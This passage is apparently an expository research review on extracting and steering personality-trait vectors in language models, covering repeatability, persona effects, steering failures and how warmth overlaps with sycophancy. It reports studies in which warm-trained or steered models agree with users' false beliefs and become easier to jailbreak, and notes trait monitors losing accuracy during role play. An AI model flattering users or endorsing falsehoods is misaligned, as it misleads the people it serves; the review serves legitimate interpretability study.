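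Scherbakov and colleagues ran the stories through Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They skipped the first 50 tokens of each story, averaged the activations over the rest and took the difference in means. To measure repeatability, they extracted each vector from separate sets of stories and computed the cosine between the results. They also tested how well each vector classified new stories, using AUROC, the probability that a random story showing the concept has a higher projection onto the vector than a random story showing its opposite. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

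With 8 stories per side, the vectors already classified well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model, but two such vectors for the same concept had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997 and the cosine 0.91 to 0.93. When Scherbakov and colleagues split the full set into two halves of 500 stories per side, the cosine between the vectors from each half was 0.994 to 0.995, an angle of about 6 degrees.

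### Why a poorly located vector can classify well

A larger version of the toy model, in which each activation has 101 entries, shows how this happens. Warm and cold stories differ on average only in the first entry, where the warm mean is 2 higher. Among stories of the same kind, every entry has a standard deviation of 0.4.

With eight stories of each kind, the estimated difference in each of the other 100 entries is wrong by about 0.2. Together, these errors form a vector of length 2, as long as the true difference, so the estimate lies about 45 degrees from the true direction. A second estimate has different errors, so the cosine between the two estimates is only about 0.5.

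Errors in the estimated direction hardly affect classification. The gap between the warm and cold means along that direction shrinks from 2 to about 1.4, while the spread of the stories stays at 0.4, so a random warm story still has a higher projection than a random cold one more than 99% of the time. The errors lower the cosine because it reflects all of them combined, but they don't widen the spread because a new story's variation doesn't tend to align with them.

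In general, if the errors are random and independent, the cosine between two estimates from N stories per side is roughly

cos ≈ 1 / (1 + r/N)

where r measures how much single stories vary relative to the size of the true difference. In the example, r is 8. The 8-story cosines in Feature Stories imply an r between 9 and 12.5, and the formula then predicts 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, just as Scherbakov and colleagues found.

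It predicts only about 0.98 for the two halves, below the observed 0.994 to 0.995. This is probably because the halves kept the two stories about each situation together, while the smaller samples drew the two sides independently. In a matched pair, the situation's effect on the activations largely cancels out. The results for halves and quarters of the dataset fit an r of about 2.5 to 3, so matching had roughly the same effect as quadrupling the number of stories.

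The same reasoning gives the ceiling for comparing two models that share a coordinate system, such as a parent and its descendant:

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(c₁ × c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the cosines between repeated extractions within each model. If both are 0.43, two models with identical sycophancy directions will have a measured cosine of 0.43, assuming the errors in the two models are unrelated. If researchers use the same stories in both models, the errors may be similar, which can make the directions look more alike than they are. Repeating the comparison with separate stories for each model avoids this.

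Some traits need much more text than others to give a repeatable direction. Scherbakov and colleagues found that repeatability was lower when the two sides of a contrast used similar words, and that word frequencies alone had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with repeatability. Egoism versus altruism, loyalty versus betrayal and truthfulness versus lying were among the slowest 5% to converge in all three models, so a small sample is riskiest for some of the traits that matter most for safety. A small pilot can identify the traits that need more text, since repeatability had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well a vector from eight stories classified new ones.

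### Changing the author, the language or the format

Two random halves of a dataset have the same story-writing models, genres and languages, but a different laboratory would probably write its own prompts and use another model to generate the text. To imitate this, Scherbakov and colleagues extracted one vector from a single language, genre or story-writing model and compared it with a vector from all the others. The table shows the median cosines, with the random halves for comparison.

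| Difference between the two sets | Stories per side in each set | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None (random halves) | 500 and 500 | 0.994–0.995 |
| Language | 200 and 800 | 0.947–0.959 |
| Genre | 100 and 900 | 0.914–0.920 |
| Model that wrote the stories | 500 and 500 | 0.865–0.873 |

The last row is the most informative because its sets are the same size as the random halves. Replacing Qwen's stories with DeepSeek's turns the vector by about 30 degrees, while drawing new stories from the same mixture turns it by 6 degrees. The vector therefore depends partly on how a particular model writes about the concept. Sampling error alone would leave the other two rows at roughly 0.99, so it can't explain them either.

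Classification doesn't reveal these differences. Vectors from one model's stories classified the other model's stories with an AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998. Feng and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote their contrasting prompts, with other models, including small open ones. They report that steering still performed well on PersonalityBench, but benchmark scores don't measure how similar the vectors were.

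Prompt format matters less. Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five formats, including plain text, a user message, and the assistant's answer to a request for a story. In Qwen3-8B, vectors from the user and assistant versions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.955. The lowest value for any two formats was 0.918, between plain text and an assistant's answer to a request that named both sides of the contrast. Scherbakov and colleagues call the vectors "almost identical", which is fair for most uses, but the differences are systematic, since each comparison used the same stories. The lowest value also reflects a difference in model as well as format, because the plain-text vectors came from the base model and the assistant vectors from the instruction-tuned one.

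Directions for personality traits were relatively stable in this test. Comforting versus tormenting and optimism versus pessimism were among the contrasts that moved least. Verbosity, calibrated certainty and several styles of reasoning moved most. Scherbakov and colleagues suggest that a new format changes the register of the text, so directions that represent register move with it. This can't be the whole explanation, because formality versus casualness is clearly a contrast in register, and it was also among the most stable.

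Mandarin stood out among the five languages. Scherbakov and colleagues subtracted one story's activations from the other's in each pair, and these differences separated Mandarin from the other languages with a median AUROC of 0.94 in Qwen3-8B and 0.98 to 0.99 in the other two models. The average Mandarin difference was displaced from that of the other languages by 9 to 12% of the vector's length. This displacement was partly the same for different concepts, so vectors extracted only from Mandarin text would all tilt somewhat in one direction, by no more than 7 degrees. In the table, a typical language is about 17 or 18 degrees from the others, so the displacement may capture only part of the difference.

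Researchers also have to choose which tokens to average. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only this choice and kept the rest of the steering method fixed. On average, the last token of the prompt gave the strongest steering, while activations from the answer alone were among the weakest, even though the behaviour appears in the answer. For personality traits, however, Ma and colleagues found a stronger signal in the answers. Neither position is clearly right for every trait, so two groups can follow the same published method but average different tokens and get vectors that behave differently.

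This matters for the usual way of extracting traits, which relies on a few contrasting system prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used five prompts of each kind. Collecting more answers to those prompts would reduce the sampling error but would not show how much the vector depends on them. They suggest testing a broader set. They also varied the form of the text they used to elicit traits from base models, which is relevant to when trait directions first appear.

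### Extracting a trait while the model plays a character

Most trait vectors come from a model in its default role as a helpful assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML paper, extracted the same traits again after prompting the model to adopt other personas. The resulting vectors differed materially, and the direction for assertiveness, for example, depended on which persona the model was playing. The differences followed a consistent pattern across traits and personas and corresponded to differences in how well the vectors worked as probes and how the model behaved when steered.

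This would be a problem for monitoring. A developer might use a vector from the default assistant to watch for manipulation in live conversations, but the vector may be least accurate during role play and persona drift, when a warning is most useful. The severity depends on how much the vector changes. A persona prompt also changes the format, and the Feature Stories results show that format alone can move a vector by 15 to 20 degrees. The fairest baseline is therefore a second prompt of similar length and style that leaves the persona unchanged.

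Other evidence suggests that personas share much of their internal machinery. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict which of two tasks a model would choose, using Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, which are much larger than the models in most of this research. They found a single direction that tracked the models' preferences as these changed across a range of prompts and situations, though a preference for certain tasks isn't a personality trait.

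*Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests that the assistant's traits partly persist when the model plays a role. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Steering with some of these features produces the assistant's characteristic traits. On average, each of these trait features was active in 82% of samples from the default assistant and 57% of samples from role-play personas. Every persona also had at least one that was active in nearly all its samples. This partial persistence may be why a vector from the default assistant would lose accuracy under a persona without becoming useless.

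These findings are compatible. A direction can carry over well enough to read out a trait even if a fresh extraction would give a noticeably different vector, as with the stories from two different authors. Trait scores can also stay the same while the direction changes, because each score depends only on where the neutral answers fall between two extremes. Ma and colleagues report that their activation-based scores varied much less than questionnaire scores when they reworded the questions or changed the role-play instructions, but this doesn't prove that the vector was stable.

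### Different vectors with the same effect

Steering with two different vectors for a trait may have the same effect. Suppose the later layers of the original two-entry toy model ignore the second entry. Adding (2, 0), (2, 5) or (2, −5) then changes the output in the same way, even though the cosine is 0.37 between the first two vectors and −0.72 between the last two.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. For a small push of strength α, the model's output scores change by approximately

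change in output ≈ α J v

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how much each output score responds to each entry of the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that J v₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ change the output equally. So does v plus any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many vectors with the same effect.

The argument assumes that the network is smooth enough for the approximation to hold, that the prompts vary enough for different levels of the trait to produce different activations, and that steering has some effect on the output. It concerns a researcher who can observe and change activations at only one layer.

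These assumptions don't guarantee that a v₀ exists. A model has many more possible tokens than entries in its activations, so every direction could in principle affect some output score. J also differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would need to have no effect on any of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that large networks respond very weakly to most directions, which makes many vectors *nearly* equivalent. That is plausible, but it needs to be tested in experiments on real models.

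In one experiment, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They then added a random perpendicular vector to each trait vector and used classifiers to score the steered text. On average, trait scores with and without the random vector differed by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers often treat as negligible. However, the random vector had a length of 1. If the trait vector was much longer, adding the random vector would have changed its direction very little, so similar scores would be expected.

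A second test used random vectors of the same length as the trait vector and looked directly at the scores for the next token. In this test, the random vectors had a large effect, changing the output 85 to 105% as much as the trait vector did in Qwen and 54 to 84% as much in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this change was smaller than the one from replacing the trait vector with a random one. But replacing it moves the activation about 1.4 times as far, so this change would be about 71% of the one from replacement even if the model responded equally to all directions. In Qwen, it was 67 to 73%.

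They also compared the difference in means with the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores of answers steered with each differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions but produced answers with similar sentiment scores. The sign of the direction of greatest variance is arbitrary, though. The test also compared the two sets of steered answers only with each other, not with unsteered ones, so perhaps neither vector changed the sentiment much.

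The experiments therefore don't fully support the conclusion that non-identifiability is a "robust geometric property". The paper's basic argument is still a valid reason to interpret cosines cautiously. A low cosine between two vectors shows that they differ, but the difference may lie in directions that barely affect the trait. Only a test of their effects can show whether the vectors steer differently, or whether a model represents the trait differently after further training.

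This is consistent with the 0.994 cosine in Feature Stories. Different vectors may produce the same behaviour, but the difference in means is a fixed calculation on activations, so it gives nearly the same direction every time if the text comes from the same source. It can also pick up the same irrelevant component every time, such as one model's writing style, so high repeatability doesn't prove that the model uses the direction.

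### Steering that fails or reverses

More text makes a vector more repeatable, but the vector can still fail on some prompts. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering often had the opposite of its intended effect on individual prompts, and that some behaviours hardly responded. Researchers have since confirmed the problem and looked for its causes.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether steering made Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, favour the answer that matched the target behaviour on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Seven styles of prompt produced vectors that pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well. This is better evidence than random perturbations for the warning that the cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't show whether they steer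 equally well.

None of the seven was reliable. An earlier paper on the same work, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports that steering raised the average preference for the matching answer with every prompt style, but moved 29 to 43% of individual cases the wrong way. In the six least steerable sets, about half moved the wrong way, as expected from a vector with no consistent effect. These percentages count shifts of any size, so they don't mean that the model changed its answer in a third of cases. Still, an average can hide many such reversals, and most of the steering results for personality traits are averages.

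*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that on three of four tasks, the difference-in-means vector had the wrong sign at most layers, so adding it produced less of the intended behaviour. The paper also measures how sharply behaviour responds to small changes in the vector along different directions. Keeping only the part of the vector that lies along the gentler directions revealed when the sign was wrong and helped to find the best layer. A simpler precaution is to try both adding and subtracting the vector on a few held-out prompts before relying on its sign.

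Braun found that two properties of the training examples predict whether steering will be reliable. The first is how closely the differences between individual positive and negative examples agree in direction, and the second is how well the two groups separate along the steering vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation also predict steerability across several model families, after controlling for other likely explanations.

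When the individual differences agree closely, the direction also converges quickly, so a trait that needs a great deal of text to locate may steer badly. More examples make the direction highly repeatable but don't solve the steering problem, because if the differences point many ways, their average still fits few of the individual cases. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for such behaviours.

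The right steering strength also varies between prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that a fixed coefficient can be too weak for one input and too strong for another. It tries to use the model's internal activations to predict, before the model finishes its answer, whether steering will succeed. If such predictions prove accurate, a system could adjust the steering strength or skip steering on prompts where it is likely to fail.

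## What does a warmth direction represent?

Researchers name a warmth direction after the text they extract it from, but warm text differs from cold text in several ways. It is usually more cheerful, agreeable and reassuring, and the difference in mean activations reflects all of these qualities. Judgements of people have the same problem, because someone who seems warm usually seems kind, sincere and happy too.

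### Warmth and competence in people

In 1968, Rosenberg and colleagues collected judgements of how similar various personality words were, then mapped the words so that similar ones were close together. The map had two main axes, one social and one intellectual. *Managing an Agent's Self-Presentational Strategies During an Interaction*, a paper on virtual characters, reports that the social axis ran from words such as *cold*, *unsociable* and *unhappy* to *warm*, *sociable* and *honest*, and the intellectual axis from words such as *foolish* and *irresponsible* to *intelligent* and *skilful*. The paper also cites research by Wojciszke and colleagues in which these two dimensions accounted for almost 82% of the variance in people's overall impressions of others they knew well.

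Psychologists now usually call the two dimensions warmth and competence, the names Fiske and colleagues used in 2007. *The neural representation of stereotype content* describes warmth as a judgement of whether someone means well, and competence as a judgement of whether they can reach their goals.

Later research, such as *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes*, divides warmth into morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy) and sociability (open, friendly, likeable). The paper reports that morality has the stronger influence on impressions. A sycophant is friendly but not honest, so whether a warmth direction overlaps with sycophancy may depend on whether the extraction text emphasises sociability or morality.

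### The arrangement of 385 traits in one model

Geng and colleagues tested whether a language model arranges traits the way people do. In an online quiz, about 3.4 million volunteers had given 77 million ratings of fictional characters, each from 1 to 100 on a two-pole scale. For every pair of scales, Geng and colleagues computed the correlation between the average ratings across 2,000 characters. Warmth and kindness, for example, correlate strongly if the characters people rate as warm are also the ones they rate as kind. Two random halves of the volunteers produced almost identical tables of correlations.

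For the model's side, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct played characters known for each end of a scale, such as the cunning Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*. It answered ten scenarios three times as each of five characters, for a total of 150 answers per end. After a judge model filtered the answers as usual, Geng and colleagues took the difference between the two ends' mean activations at layer 20 for each of 385 scales, then computed the correlations between these vectors. Cosine similarities gave practically the same table.

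They compared the two tables using the Mantel correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the values for each pair of traits in one table and the values for the same pairs in the other. Suppose people's ratings correlate at 0.8 for warm and kind, 0.2 for kind and clever, and 0.1 for warm and clever. A model with 0.6, 0.1 and 0.0 for the same pairs would have a Mantel correlation of almost 1, because its values are lower but follow the same pattern.

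The 385 scales form 73,920 pairs, and the Mantel correlation across them was 0.765. The pairs are not independent, since each trait appears in 384 of them, so Geng and colleagues tested what chance would produce by shuffling the trait labels in the model's table 10,000 times. The shuffled correlations had a standard deviation of 0.004, and none came near 0.765.

Synonyms could inflate the result. A model could match people on a pair like *kind* and *kind-hearted* because the words mean the same thing, without matching how people relate personality traits more broadly. Geng and colleagues therefore grouped the scales that people treat as nearly interchangeable and removed every pair within a group, about a fifth of the total. The correlation fell only to 0.708. Agreement was highest for scales with an obvious effect on behaviour, such as empath to psychopath, and close to zero for the quiz's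 Coke to Pepsi scale.

### Two main components

Geng and colleagues next looked for the principal components of the 385 vectors, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first accounted for 37% of the variance, the second for 22%, and no other for as much as 10%. Scales such as knowledgeable to ignorant and deep to shallow contributed most to the first, which they interpret as intellectual competence. The second included the scales warm to cold, friendly to unfriendly and forgiving to vengeful, and they interpret it as social warmth.

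This resembles the map Rosenberg and colleagues drew, even though the extraction gave the model no information about how traits relate. The components are somewhat more mixed than their labels suggest. The first also includes small to big vocabulary and vague to precise, so it may partly track how elaborate the text is. The second includes joyful to miserable, sunny to gloomy and grumpy to cheery, so in this model the main axis of warmth is also an axis of mood. People also mix warmth with mood. *Unhappy* was at the cold end of Rosenberg's social axis, and *Relations of social cognition with affective states* links warmth to how positive an impression someone makes. The two components leave 41% of the variance unexplained, and explaining 90% took 21 components.

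### How much the characters contribute

The choice of characters may have raised the model's agreement with people. Geng and colleagues picked the five characters with the most extreme human ratings for each end of a scale. Only 877 different characters filled the 3,850 places across the 385 scales, so each character appears more than four times on average. If the characters people rate as warmest are also those they rate as kindest, the model plays the same characters for both scales, and the two vectors will resemble each other partly for that reason. Part of the pattern in the human ratings would then enter the model's results through the prompts.

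Prompts that name only the trait avoid this. Geng and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on the 220 scales for which all three worked. The Mantel correlation was 0.775 when prompts named both a character and a trait, 0.707 with only a character, and 0.635 with only a trait. Characters alone gave closer agreement than traits alone, as expected if shared characters account for some of the match. But named characters may also produce clearer examples. Without them, the model often failed to act out the harmful end of a scale, and a third of the 54 morally loaded scales had too few usable answers. The trait-only correlation is still far above chance and is the safer estimate of how closely the model's arrangement matches the human one.

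The individual vectors also depended on the characters. When Geng and colleagues extracted vectors for the same trait from different pairs of characters, the vectors had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for vectors of different traits. The vectors therefore carry information about the trait, but each also carries a good deal of information about the pair of characters used to extract it.

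### Reading personality from dialogue

The vectors came from answers to invented scenarios. To test the vectors on other text, Geng and colleagues collected lines from Wikiquote for 256 characters they had not used in the extraction. They ran each character's lines through Qwen, averaged the activations, and correlated the average with each of the 385 trait vectors. This gave a personality profile for each character, which they compared with the human ratings.

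Across all 385 scales, the median correlation per character was 0.33, and about 19 in 20 characters had a positive correlation. On the 195 scales where the human and model tables agreed best, the median was 0.40, and the correlation for Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* reached 0.77.

These results don't establish that the method can tell characters apart. Raw readouts differ between traits whatever the text, so the model may give most characters a similar profile. If human ratings of most characters also lean towards that profile, the correlations will be positive even if the method can't tell characters apart. Geng and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the traits, which doesn't rule out this explanation. Comparing the readouts from each character's dialogue with a different character's ratings would test it.

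The readout sometimes disagrees with people's ratings of a character. People rate Little John, Robin Hood's companion, as warm, but he speaks bluntly, and the model's activations on his lines lie towards the cold and self-interested ends of the scales. Aladdin's quick talk gives a studious, disciplined profile, although people see him as a spontaneous goof-off. Geng and colleagues conclude that the readout tracks how a character speaks, which may differ from what the character is like. Similarly, a high warmth readout for a chatbot is evidence that its text sounds warm, but it could use a warm tone while giving advice that harms the user.

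Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers one model and includes no steering. It is evidence that traits are arranged in the same way in Qwen and in people. It doesn't establish that these directions affect Qwen's output, or that other model families have the same arrangement.

### Training models to be warm

Research on behaviour suggests that warmth has side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, along with OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o, on 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations. GPT-4o had first rewritten the answers in a warmer style, under instructions to keep the content the same.

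The original models answered 4 to 35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

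The warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher than the original models' when the user stated no belief or emotion. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Only about 4 of those 11 points are specific to agreeing with the user, and the rest is a general loss of accuracy. The full 11 points are nevertheless usually quoted as evidence of sycophancy.

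Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
- Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- Three of the models also received *cold* training on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct and neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the loss.
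- System prompts that asked for warmth, with no training at all, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

The controls are good evidence that something in the warm style caused the errors, but they don't isolate warmth. According to a preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher prompted GPT-4o to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, offer reassurance and encouragement, and validate the user's feelings. Their prompt for cold answers removed all of this. A model trained on the warm answers therefore learned validation together with friendliness, and validating a feeling can easily lead to endorsing the belief behind it.

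In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) investigated whether such harms are inherent in warmth or come from how researchers build the data. They report that warm fine-tuning also made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in refusals on AdvBench, but a model can keep refusing plain harmful requests and still become easier to trick. Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming answers. They report that this reduced the problem in experiments on four models. If the side effects depend on who the model is being warm to, warmth doesn't always cause them.

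Agreeableness has a similar link with sycophancy. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 open-weight models play characters who differed in agreeableness. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, with correlations as high as 0.87 (in Llama 3.1 8B). The smallest Qwen model was sycophantic whatever character it played, so its results could not show a relationship. In gpt-oss-20b the correlation was −0.48, which is evidence against the idea that every language model must learn this link.

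All three studies concern traits that change together in a model's behaviour, but none compared a warmth direction with a sycophancy direction. There are at least two possible explanations. The traits may share a direction inside the model, so that raising one raises the other. Or they may have separate directions, and the warm training text or the agreeable character may increase both.

### Steering warmth and sycophancy

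If two trait directions overlap, steering an activation along one also changes its projection onto the other. The change equals the distance moved times the cosine similarity of the two directions. Suppose the toy model's warmth direction is (2, 0) and its sycophancy direction is (1, 1), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.71. Moving an activation 2 units away from sycophancy then lowers its warmth projection by 1.4. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so moving the activation 2 units towards warmth raises its sycophancy projection by the same amount.

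Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues ran the most direct test so far in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026). They extracted vectors for both traits, mainly using Llama 2 7B Chat. For warmth, they had commercial models answer 1,000 prompts at five levels, from very cold to very warm, while keeping the facts, the advice and the degree of agreement with the user fixed. GPT-6 Astra then reviewed the answers without seeing their labels. It found no answers that endorsed the user's belief, at any level of warmth, in the 503 cases where a good answer had to contradict the user. This contrast isolates warmth much better than the one in the warm training data.

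The two vectors still pointed in similar directions. Ogasawara and colleagues steered the model with them, and the table shows the percentages of two-choice questions on which the model favoured the sycophantic or the warm answer.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Subtract sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Add warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Subtract sycophancy and add warmth | 51.5 | 30.0 |
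| The same, with overlap between the vectors corrected | 51.5 | 42.0–43.0 |

Subtracting sycophancy made the model much colder. Its warmth score of 26.5 was well below the 50 that random choices would give, so the model preferred very cold answers, which general damage to its judgement can't explain. Adding warmth did not change sycophancy, but this is weak evidence against an overlap because sycophancy was already near its maximum and the warmth vector raised warmth by only 4.5 points. Subtracting warmth would be a better test, since sycophancy had plenty of room to fall.

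The correction gives each trait its own coordinate, so that changing one coordinate doesn't change the other. It recovered part of the lost warmth, but the warmth score stayed almost 20 points below the unsteered model's. The overlap of the two vectors therefore cannot explain all of the link between the traits. Ogasawara and colleagues note that, even after the correction, the average activations for *high* sycophancy and *low* warmth remained close together. They treat this as an explanation for the loss, but it would instead suggest that subtracting sycophancy makes the model warmer.

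They also suspect that some of their examples show both traits. The sycophancy questions are the more likely source, because agreement was carefully controlled in the warm answers. A plot of the activations had hardly any examples in the region for warm but not sycophantic text, even though the warm answers were written to be warm without being sycophantic. A monitor based on this sycophancy direction might therefore flag kind, honest replies as sycophantic.

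Warmth vectors can also capture superficial properties of the text. Cold answers tend to be short, and Ogasawara and colleagues only partly equalised the lengths. A classifier using just seven surface features of an answer labelled it cold, neutral or warm with 66% accuracy, compared with 74% for a classifier that used its words and 40% for always guessing the most common label. Some of what the vector adds to an answer may therefore be length and layout.

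### More than one kind of sycophancy

Warmth's overlap with sycophancy may also depend on the kind of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separated agreement with false facts from agreement with opinions. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.84, and each steered both behaviours about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the fact vector moved factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points and the opinion vector moved opinion sycophancy by 59, but swapping the vectors reduced these effects to 11 and 19 points. Referring to "the sycophancy direction" is therefore misleading for Llama, though reasonable for Gemma. In Llama, warmth could overlap with one kind of sycophancy and hardly at all with the other.

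A direction that affects sycophancy does not necessarily represent sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for various roles, not extracted for sycophancy, and found that their effects on it could rival those of a vector that was. Many directions apparently affect how readily a model agrees, so the finding that warmth is one of them would be more informative if researchers compared its effect with those of unrelated traits.

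### Positive mood

The main evidence from a large commercial model concerns emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions*, activating the patterns for "happy", "loving" and "calm" led the model to agree with inaccurate statements. *The Geometry of Yes*, a LessWrong forum post, adds that suppressing the positive emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher.

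This is causal evidence, because the experimenters changed the activations and sycophancy followed. It resembles the result in Llama 2, where reducing sycophancy made the model colder. "Loving" is close to warmth, but "happy" and "calm" are not especially social, so positive mood may account for part of the link. Geng and colleagues' second component, which mixes friendly and cheerful scales, fits this explanation. One could test it by extracting a warmth vector from pairs of texts with the same mood, such as a sad but affectionate letter and a sad but distant one, and checking whether the vector still affects sycophancy.

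### Empathy

Empathy is the part of warmth that researchers have most often tried to extract separately. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) found directions in three small models that separated empathic from non-empathic text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996. The test was too easy for this to mean much. Random directions averaged 0.50, which is chance, but with a standard deviation of 0.24, and one in twenty exceeded 0.857. The paper also reports that one of the models, Phi-3-mini, could detect empathy in text written by Claude and GPT-4. It concludes that empathy is "model-agnostic", but this result doesn't show how Claude or GPT-4 represents empathy.

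Empathy is easier to detect in a model's activations than to control. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that decodable empathy directions produce "at most partial shifts" in automated empathy scores. One possible reason is that many chat models are empathic by default, which leaves little room for an increase.

Empathy also has several parts. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a framework that divides supportive replies into emotional reactions, interpretations of what the other person feels, and questions that explore those feelings. They extracted a direction for each part in three models. Steering shifted the empathy scores consistently, but steering one part also changed the others, so the directions were only partly separable. Persona prompts likewise changed the whole profile rather than a single part. Two models could therefore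 have the same overall warmth score even if one mostly expresses sympathy and the other mostly asks questions.

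## Do different model families arrange traits in the same way?

Researchers can test whether a trait such as warmth is close to the same other traits in Qwen and Llama, but not whether it points the same way, because models from different families have unrelated coordinates. In open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the same traits largely lie close together, and the arrangements are most similar along the broadest dimensions of personality. The models differ more in how strongly their traits overlap. The closest match comes from a study in which every model processed the same texts, which probably accounts for part of the similarity.

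### Comparing two tables of cosines

The method correlates the cosines between traits in one model with the cosines between the same traits in another. Suppose two models have vectors for warm, cheerful and stern:

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and cheerful | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Warm and stern | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Cheerful and stern | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Each column has a mean of about −0.07. Subtracting it leaves (0.67, −0.43, −0.23) for model A and (0.47, −0.33, −0.13) for model B. Multiplying these row by row and adding up gives 0.487. The squares add up to 0.687 for A and 0.347 for B, so the correlation is

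0.487 / √(0.687 × 0.347) ≈ 0.997

Three pairs are too few to show that the models arrange traits in the same way, even with a nearly perfect correlation. If the labels *warm* and *cheerful* were swapped in model B, the correlation would still be 0.92. Three labels can be assigned in only six ways, so the correct assignment would have the highest correlation one time in six by chance. Two unrelated tables with three random values each would correlate above 0.9 about one time in seven.

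A set of n traits has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 traits give 10 pairs and 1,036 give 536,130. The cosines of these pairs are not independent. If warmth points almost the same way as cheerfulness, sternness must have nearly the same cosine with both. An ordinary significance test treats the pairs as independent and so overstates the evidence. A permutation test like the one Geng and colleagues ran on 385 traits avoids this, because shuffling the labels preserves the dependencies between pairs.

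Even a convincing correlation doesn't show how large the cosines are, and it depends on which end of a trait the researcher treats as positive. Replacing *stern* with *lenient* reverses that trait's vector and flips the sign of two cosines in each table. The correlation then drops to 0.94, although neither model has changed.

### A thousand concepts in three models

Scherbakov and colleagues applied the method to the 1,036 concept vectors from Feature Stories, using the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b. The models have different numbers of layers, so they matched layers by relative depth, within the middle third of each network. They measured two kinds of correlation and the typical difference between corresponding cosines. All three pairs of models agreed strongly at every depth, and Qwen and Llama agreed more closely towards the later layers.

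Scherbakov and colleagues also compared the models one concept at a time, because agreement over half a million pairs could hide a few concepts with quite different neighbours. They took each concept's list of cosines with the other 1,035 and calculated the rank correlation between models. The median was 0.987, and nine in ten concepts scored above 0.967. Dispositions scored especially high, with *setting boundaries* and *active listening* above 0.994. Problem-solving procedures were among the weakest, with *working backward from the goal* at 0.896 and *exact closed-form solution* at 0.868, perhaps because a short story is an awkward way to convey a mathematical technique.

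The cosines were also similar in size. Scherbakov and colleagues grouped neighbouring concepts in Qwen and then measured the average cosine within each group in all three models. Here are four of the groups.

| Group | Concepts | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and care | 67 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Honesty and owning up | 42 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Control and dominance | 74 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
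| Creativity and imagination | 63 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

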